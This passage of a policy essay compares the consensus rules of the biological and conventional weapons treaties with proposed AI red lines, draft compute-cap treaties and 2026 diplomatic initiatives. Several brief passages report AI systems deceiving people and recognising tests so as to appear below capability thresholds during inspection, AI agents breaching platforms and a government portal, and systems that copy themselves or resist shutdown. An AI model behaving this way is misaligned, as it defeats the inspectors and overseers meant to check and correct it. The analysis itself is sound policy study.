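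Supporters could use an outside process to put pressure on governments in the CCW, as Norway's talks on cluster munitions put pressure on the United States in 2007. A group that started negotiating on autonomous weapons in 2027 could put similar pressure on the holdouts before the experts finish in 2028. Russia might not respond, since it didn't change its position when others negotiated the mine and cluster munitions bans. China, India and the United States might care more, because their partners and customers would be taking part in the talks.

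## What the two cases imply for AI red lines

An AI red line is a proposed international prohibition on a specified AI behaviour or use, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. The BWC and CCW give reason to ask who would agree on any such line, who could later tighten it, and whether anyone would check compliance from the start. Most proposals address only some of these questions.

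### The Global Call and the draft treaties

More than 300 prominent people have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the non-profits French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society have run since September 2025. It asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". In late November 2026, governments were still far from such an agreement.

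The organisers leave the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats, and give examples without endorsing them. These include bans on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that people cannot shut down immediately. The organisers want any treaty to include auditable verification and an independent oversight body from the start, but do not say how its members would vote or change the rules.

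The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because they are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times used the same phrase to describe a drawback of consensus in the CCW. The organisers also cite the BWC as proof that rivals can cooperate. The example is fair for the original ban, and they acknowledge that the Chemical Weapons Convention went further by creating a body to verify compliance.

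Published draft treaties are more specific. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The draft is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, until it is safe to do so. It limits the computation used for training, the process that produces a model from data. This computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

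Under the draft, states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². This limit is strict enough to have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Verification would start at the same time as the agreement. Members would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and move any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Inspectors would check the code for each monitored run and approve it in writing before the run could start.

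An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. It would decide by consensus, and if the two disagreed, the existing rules would stay in force. The head of a technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. Scher and colleagues kept the council small because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent.

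The same rule could weaken inspections. The council approves challenge inspections, and all its "proactive" decisions need consensus. On a plain reading, either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it takes three quarters of the council to stop one. The draft partly compensates by supporting each country's own intelligence gathering.

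An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development. It borrowed principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, both of which rely on international inspectors.

### What governments did in 2026

Governments have so far supported much looser ideas. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The appeal asks companies for mandatory pre-release testing of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, according to Asianet Newsable's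 *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

The appeal is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. The first 22 leaders to endorse it did not include those of the United States, China, Britain or France. By November, 32 states and the European Commission supported it.

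Guterres went a little further on 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked UN members to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. But his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had explained beforehand that the framework would help countries build their own safety systems and would not be a treaty or a regulation, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office in December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

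The United States and China set up a separate dialogue in September to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. Neither mentions verification, and they differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing models before release.

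Even the warning channel needs further agreement. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

Trump and Xi Jinping may have agreed on something closer to a red line when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had accepted that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese account was vaguer, quoting Xi as saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both versions. The same day, American diplomats in Geneva were helping to weaken the draft mandate on autonomous weapons. The two positions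 are compatible if Washington accepts the principle but not a binding rule. Because the principle covers only "major" actions, each army would also decide for itself when it applies.

Trump also told the Shenzhen gathering that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, the Brazilian magazine Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. In February, at a summit in Spain, the United States and China had declined to sign even non-binding principles on military AI, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*. The article reports that 35 of the more than 80 countries at the summit endorsed the principles.

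The White House has its own accord with American companies, which Trump and technology executives signed in September. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. The Associated Press reported at the time, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that it was voluntary and covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

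| Proposal | Who decides | How a line could be tightened | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Governments, by a route they have yet to choose | Not specified | From the start |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | United States and China, by consensus | Both must agree, except for 30-day emergency changes | From the start |
| Finnish–Norwegian appeal | UN members | No line set | Something to explore |
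| Bridgetown framework | UN members, then each country at home | Through national rules | Independent oversight, with no body named |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Both must agree | None announced |
| White House accord | The companies and the US government | The companies must agree | An external auditor |

No government backs either of the two proposals that include verification from the start. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

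### The warning and its weak points

The history of the BWC and the CCW suggests that if states adopt an AI red line by consensus, they may never tighten it. Even the most reluctant signatory must find the original line acceptable, and any later attempt to tighten it will need that state's consent. Because AI will improve faster than the members review their rules, an unchanged line will restrain less each year.

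The claim about the reluctant signatory needs qualifying, because consensus does not weaken every part of an agreement equally. BWC members accepted a very broad ban but no inspections. Many of them had no plans for the weapons they were giving up, whereas inspections would have burdened governments immediately. A consensus red line on AI could similarly become a sweeping promise to keep AI under human control, with no test of what that means and nobody to apply one. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting already reads like such a promise.

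Negotiators can sometimes make a treaty without a reluctant state, as they did with land mines. For an AI treaty, the absence of the United States or China would be a serious weakness, because most frontier development takes place in those two countries.

A treaty's amendment clause determines whether tightening it later needs every state's consent, and drafters can choose that clause. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate procedure for technical changes to its annexes. A change takes effect if no member objects, and if one does, the members' conference can settle it by vote. In 2019 members added the Novichok nerve agents to the convention's lists. But the BWC shows that a written voting rule is not enough if members never use it.

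Requiring unanimous consent would also protect a strict red line. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, neither China nor the United States could raise the 10²⁴ limit without the other's consent. For anyone who wants strong red lines, unanimity is therefore mainly a problem if the first version is weak.

Starting small is therefore risky. Scher and colleagues suggest approaching their agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building, because arms control has historically developed that way. In their nuclear treaties, for example, Washington and Moscow relied on satellites and other national means to check missile limits in 1972, and accepted extensive on-site inspections in 1991. But they negotiated a new agreement each time, and the 1972 limits on offensive missiles were meant to last only five years. BWC members started with confidence-building reports in 1986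 and still have no inspections forty years later.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10²¹ (10²⁴ divided by 3⁵) after five years, the usual gap between BWC review conferences. Their draft would not require the developer even to report that run, because the reporting threshold is 10²². Over the two years that CCW members gave their experts in November, the computing needed would fall ninefold.

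Future progress may not match the historical average. The draft would restrict research partly to slow progress, but a single invention can speed it up. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about seven.

A rule about behaviour would go out of date more slowly than a numerical limit on computing, but inspectors would find it harder to check. A ban on systems that copy themselves without permission would cover designs nobody has thought of yet, just as the BWC's purpose-based ban covers new organisms. But someone would have to decide whether a particular model had that ability, and the tests would need regular updates. Scher and colleagues combine the two approaches, with a general ban on developing superintelligence and numerical limits on training.

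### Reasons to expect a better result

One reply to the warning is that even a bare ban can create a norm, as the BWC may have done. A simple international statement that only people may decide to launch nuclear weapons could work the same way, because few leaders would want to argue the opposite.

The reply is weaker when applied to limits on what companies may develop. Biological weapons were unpopular and of doubtful military use, while the most capable AI models are valuable products and a source of national prestige. A norm also restrains people more when others can see them break it, and companies can train models in private.

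One could also reply that AI red lines need fewer states to agree. If each state had an independent 1% chance of objecting, a two-member group would fail to agree 2% of the time, while the CCW's 128 members would fail 72% of the time. Scher and colleagues rely on this advantage, since they expect a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states or hold back those states' AI development.

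But rivals object more often than 1% of the time. If the United States and China each supported half of all proposals to tighten a line, independently of each other, only a quarter would have the support of both. In the veto-player model, two states that want very different things can leave as little room for agreement as a hundred states would. A deal between only the United States and China also might not last. Scher and colleagues think that without global enforcement, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

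The best reason for optimism may be that both governments fear losing control of AI. A biological weapon mainly threatens the state it is aimed at, but an AI system that escapes its operators could harm the country that built it. This risk has become less hypothetical with recent incidents. VOA mentions the hundreds of agents built with OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an OpenAI agent that Australia said had breached a government health data portal. A state that worries about such incidents might want stricter rules for its own protection, and would then agree to them without concessions.

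The warning channel is some evidence of shared fear, but so far only enough fear to exchange warnings. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. He notes that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Washington also stepped up its restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

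Fear may not unite the UN's wider membership. In the interview *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg observes that governments can agree that AI is risky but disagree sharply about what the risks are, particularly between richer and poorer countries. At Bridgetown, many participants were as interested in access to computing power as in controls on frontier models.

Defenders of consensus can also reasonably reply that majority rule would drive away the states that matter most. A government that leads in AI has more to lose from being outvoted than one that only buys the technology, and 190 states could easily outvote the two leaders. Scher and colleagues expect powerful countries to join an agreement only if it suits their security and economic interests. The International Whaling Commission, for example, adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling by majority vote, and Japan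 eventually left and resumed commercial hunting.

### One threshold under different rules

Suppose 40 states sign a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, using compute as a rough measure of a model's capability. Each year, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third. After five years, a developer who stays within the limit can train a model that would have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at signing. To restore the limit's original effect, 39 members want to lower it to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The remaining member, where several leading AI companies are based, refuses.

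If amendments need consensus, the holdout can keep the limit at 10²⁴ for everyone without breaking or leaving the treaty, and its companies benefit from every improvement in algorithms. It can also trade its consent for concessions, such as an end to export controls on chips. The other 39 can adopt the lower limit at home, but their own companies would then face stricter rules than their competitors.

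Now suppose the number is in a technical annex, which members can change by majority vote, and any member can opt out of a change within 90 days. The 39 adopt the lower limit, and the holdout keeps the old one. If its companies carry out 60% of the training runs between the two limits, the new rule covers only 40% of the runs it was meant to stop. Other members may then opt out too, to protect their own industries. Norway similarly opted out of the whaling moratorium by formally objecting, and it still hunts whales commercially.

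The 39 could make opting out expensive. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by scientists from China and Western countries, proposes a similar measure, opening global markets only to countries whose regulations pass an international audit. This would work best against a holdout whose companies earn much of their income abroad, but it would also hurt the 39 if their businesses depended on the holdout's models.

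An expiry date works differently because it changes what happens when members fail to agree. Suppose the treaty lapses after five years unless all forty members renew it. Improvements in algorithms have reduced its effect from 6 to 2 on the strictness scale used earlier, and the holdout most prefers 2. Under ordinary consensus, the holdout would refuse any change. If the alternative is no treaty, at 0, it will accept anything below 4, because it also wants limits on its rivals. The other members could then recover nearly half of the strictness they had lost.

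The expiry date can also backfire. If the holdout most prefers 0.5, it will accept only a renewal below 1, which is weaker than the existing treaty. And if the 39 fear having no treaty more than the holdout does, they may agree to whatever it asks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a similar deadline, although its members could decide by majority. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, as part of a package in which the nuclear powers made political promises about disarmament. States without nuclear weapons have had no comparable leverage since.

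Drafters could instead write the tightening into the original treaty. The limit would fall by a factor of three every year unless all forty members agreed to stop it. To escape the cuts, the holdout would then have to get everyone else's consent or withdraw. This is a stricter version of the "red-light" rule from the BWC talks. But a future holdout would have to accept it at the founding conference, when it could still refuse. And if algorithms improved more slowly than expected, one very cautious member could keep the limit falling until it banned harmless work.

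| Rule | What the holdout can do | Limit for the other 39 | Limit for the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment by consensus | Block the cut for everyone | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Majority vote on an annex, with opt-out | Exempt itself | 4 × 10²¹ | 10²⁴ |
| Expiry unless all renew | End the treaty, or demand a price for renewal | None if it refuses | None if it refuses |
| Automatic cuts unless all agree to stop | Withdraw | 4 × 10²¹ | None after withdrawal |

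None of these rules can force a powerful state to accept a limit it is determined to avoid. They differ in whether its refusal also blocks the other members and in how much it gives up by refusing. An opt-out lets the others act without the holdout, but if few countries lead in a technology, the holdout may be the only member whose limit matters.

### Where the weapons analogy fails

Governments own the weapons that the CCW restricts, but private companies develop most advanced AI. A state that accepts a red line must therefore pass laws and enforce them against some of its most valuable companies. The state may also know less about the companies' models than the companies do, which is why the US–China warning channel depends on domestic reporting rules.

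Private ownership also gives governments more ways to act without a treaty. At Bridgetown, Mottley argued that Barbados should be able to make an off switch a condition of buying an AI system, Berliner Zeitung reports. French President Emmanuel Macron said that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, before entering a market (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Neither measure needs Russian or American consent. A small country may have little bargaining power, but the European Union has a market that few AI companies would want to lose.

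Training an AI model is easier to inspect than biological work, but a finished model is harder. Unlike biological work, training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. Inspectors could count the chips and watch the buildings that house them. This advantage shrinks as algorithms improve and developers need fewer chips, and it largely disappears once a model exists, because a model is a set of files that someone can copy and send abroad. Inspectors can hardly verify that a government has deleted every copy, although they can verify that it has destroyed a missile.

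An AI model, unlike a sample of anthrax, may also react to being tested. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned in July 2026 that frontier models can deceive people and recognise when someone is testing them, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. A model could therefore appear to be below a capability threshold during an inspection and behave differently afterwards.

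A ban that most countries obey may also do less good for AI than for mines. The mine ban protects people even though Russia ignores it, because fewer minefields mean fewer deaths. Scher and colleagues argue that a single superintelligence built anywhere could threaten everyone, in which case 160 compliant members would not make up for one developer outside the treaty. Not everyone accepts that premise, and it does not apply to every proposed red line. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance, for example, would help people in each country that obeyed it.

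Finally, both weapons treaties mainly address what governments do deliberately. Scher and colleagues cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning a technology before it spreads, but point out that it does not address making such a laser by accident. A company could build an AI system that crosses a red line without intending to or even noticing. A rule to prevent this would have to restrict work that looks harmless at the time, and governments have been reluctant to accept such restrictions even on weapons.
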